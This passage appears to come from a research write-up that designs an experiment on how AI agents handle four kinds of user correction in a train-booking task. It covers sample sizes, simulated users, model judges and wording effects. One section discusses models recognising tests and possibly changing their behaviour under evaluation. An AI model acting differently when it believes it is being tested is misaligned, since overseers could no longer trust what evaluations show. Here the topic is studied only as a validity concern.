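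| Later decision | No correction | Goal | Constraint | Fact | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Same trip next week | 6:10 | **9:00** | **9:00** | **9:00** | 6:10 |
| (b) Return, 6:30 at 30 euros or 8:30 at 60 | 6:30 | **8:30** | **8:30** | 6:30 | 6:30 |
| (c) Return, 6:30 at 30 euros or 8:30 at 90 | 6:30 | 6:30 | **8:30** | 6:30 | 6:30 |
| (d) Colleague's outbound trip | 6:10 | 6:10 | 6:10 | **9:00** | 6:10 |

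Suppose the person has added the constraint. The agent drops the 6:10, buys the 9:00 and cancels the taxi, which counts as uptake. Without compaction, it then picks the 9:00, the 8:30 twice, and the 9:00 for the colleague. It has made all three required changes, but the change to the colleague's booking is unwarranted and costs the colleague 30 euros.

Suppose that, with compaction, the agent picks the 9:00, the 6:30, the 6:30 and the 6:10. Only one of the three required changes remains. Perhaps the summary recorded that the person takes the 9:00 but not the rule behind that choice.

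The person now has to repeat the rule, so they have sent two messages instead of one. Even if every booking is right afterwards, the adjusted success is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 67%. Finally, the person lifts the rule, and the agent should consider the 6:30 again.

An unexplained edit requires none of these later changes, so the agent can apply it too widely but not too narrowly. For edits, the test of persistence is whether a summary turns one changed booking into a standing rule. Discrimination can't be measured in a single run, because it requires comparing many valid corrections with many mistaken ones.

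### How many runs it would take

Suppose agents take up one kind of correction 85% of the time and another 75% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

independent runs, or 250 in round numbers. Comparing all four kinds means six comparisons between pairs, and a simple adjustment for that raises the number to about 380.

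A test that combines the four kinds of correction with two timings, compaction or none, and valid or mistaken corrections has 32 combinations. At 250 runs each, it would take 8,000 runs per model. A smaller test could use only valid corrections and split 250 runs per kind across the four combinations of timing and compaction. This is enough to compare the kinds on average, but with about 62 runs per combination, it could easily miss an effect such as compaction harming constraints more than facts.

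The runs also have to be independent, but repeated runs of the same task are correlated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that repeating the same tasks brings diminishing returns. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, ten runs on each of 25 tasks provide about as much information as 250 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 68 independent runs. The same 250 runs spread over 125 tasks, with two runs each, provide about as much as 192. The loss would probably be smaller here, because every task appears in all four conditions and its general difficulty cancels out. But if one task's constraint is confusing, it will worsen the results of every run with that constraint.

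Very small tests can easily produce the wrong ranking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that with only three runs per combination of coding agent and model, the weaker of two combinations comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent to detect a difference of two percentage points. Each of those nine runs covers a whole benchmark, so the recommendation doesn't justify using fewer than 250 runs here.

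### Would simulated users correct agents as people do?

Thousands of runs are too many for human participants, so researchers would want models to play the user. But simulated users are easier for the agent to work with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which were more polite and less accusatory.

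The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With American participants on a smaller set of tasks, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one simulated user can't represent both groups.

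Simulators seem better at judging when to object than what to object to. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator in their TellOnce study with five real researchers. It recognized 95% of the moments when a researcher had corrected the agent, but identified the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' test on 89 recorded coding sessions, the best simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for how closely its replies matched the real user's. In about half of its replays, it also asked for work the user had never requested.

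Because the test varies the content of the correction, researchers should write the corrections in advance, as DeskCraft does with its messages, and use a simulator only to answer the agent's questions. They could then repeat a smaller set of tasks with people, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend, and check whether the four kinds of correction rank in the same order.

### Can a model do the scoring?

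In the train task, a program can read the answers from the booking records, but automatic checks can be too strict. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's check had marked as failures. An agent that asks before buying the 8:30, for example, should lose points for cost but not for reach.

Other tasks, such as writing a report, need a judge. Models judge well when the question is narrow. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judging model agreed with people on 95.7% of specific criteria for phone agents. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that judges struggle to decide whether a coding agent followed its instructions, because they have to track its actions across a long log. *iOSWorld* (2026) found that larger judges, or judges from the same family as the agent, did not agree with people any better, and that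 GPT-5.4 as a judge rejected too many runs.

A judge's errors make differences harder to detect, even when they are equally common for every kind of correction. If the judge mislabels 5% of the runs that show uptake and 5% of those that don't, uptake rates of 85% and 75% appear as 81.5% and 72.5%, and the test needs about 340 runs per condition instead of 250. Errors that are more common for one kind of correction are worse, because they can create a difference that isn't there. Questions about a long log, such as "did the agent respect the constraint throughout?", carry that risk, so it is safer to ask whether a particular plan contains a departure before 7:00.

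### Does it matter if the agent notices the test?

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance. It is less clear how much this changes what they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes studies with mixed results. In one, making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, in a direction that varied by model. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

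The agent's awareness that it is being tested is a problem mainly if some corrections look more like a test than others. For example, a false claim about a train might seem more planted than a changed departure time. Researchers could ask a separate model to rate how artificial each session looks and check whether the ratings differ by kind of correction. They should also choose believable errands, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Some artificiality will remain. When *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) recreated 50 real coding tasks, the simulated sessions were noticeably less realistic than the originals.

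### Is it the kind or the wording?

Wording alone can produce a difference as large as the one this test is meant to detect. In a small experiment, Lin, Li and colleagues told the model what the user had meant and also instructed it to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer, and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. If the fact corrections said "ignore the old timetable" and the constraint corrections had no such phrase, the fact corrections might well do better for that reason.

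The four typed messages in the train task each have twelve words, but they don't contain equal amounts of information. The goal clarification, for example, includes a price, so the agent knows exactly when to accept an early train. Each correction therefore needs perhaps ten versions, some longer, some with a reason and some without. Researchers can then check whether results vary more between kinds of correction or between wordings of the same kind. If they vary more between wordings, people would gain more from advice on phrasing than from choosing the right kind of correction.

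### What would show that the distinction is useless?

Distinguishing between the four kinds of correction would have no practical value for users if agents scored equally well with all four on every measure, and nearly as well as when they had the information from the start.

An agent can't get this result by ignoring the distinction. An agent that treats every correction as a ban on the person's early departures would get all four later decisions right after a constraint, three after a goal clarification, and only one after a fact correction or an edit. No fixed set of bookings would score the same for all four kinds of correction, because the right answers for goals and constraints differ only in decision (c).

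A small test misses most differences, so finding no difference between two kinds of correction doesn't show that their uptake rates are similar. If the true uptake rate is 85% for both kinds, showing that their rates are within five percentage points of each other takes about 870 independent runs per kind.

Researchers could repeat the test with a label on each message, such as "correction of fact", to find out whether developers should build the distinction into their products. If the labels improved none of the five measures, developers would have no reason to ask users for them, even if agents handled some kinds of correction better than others.
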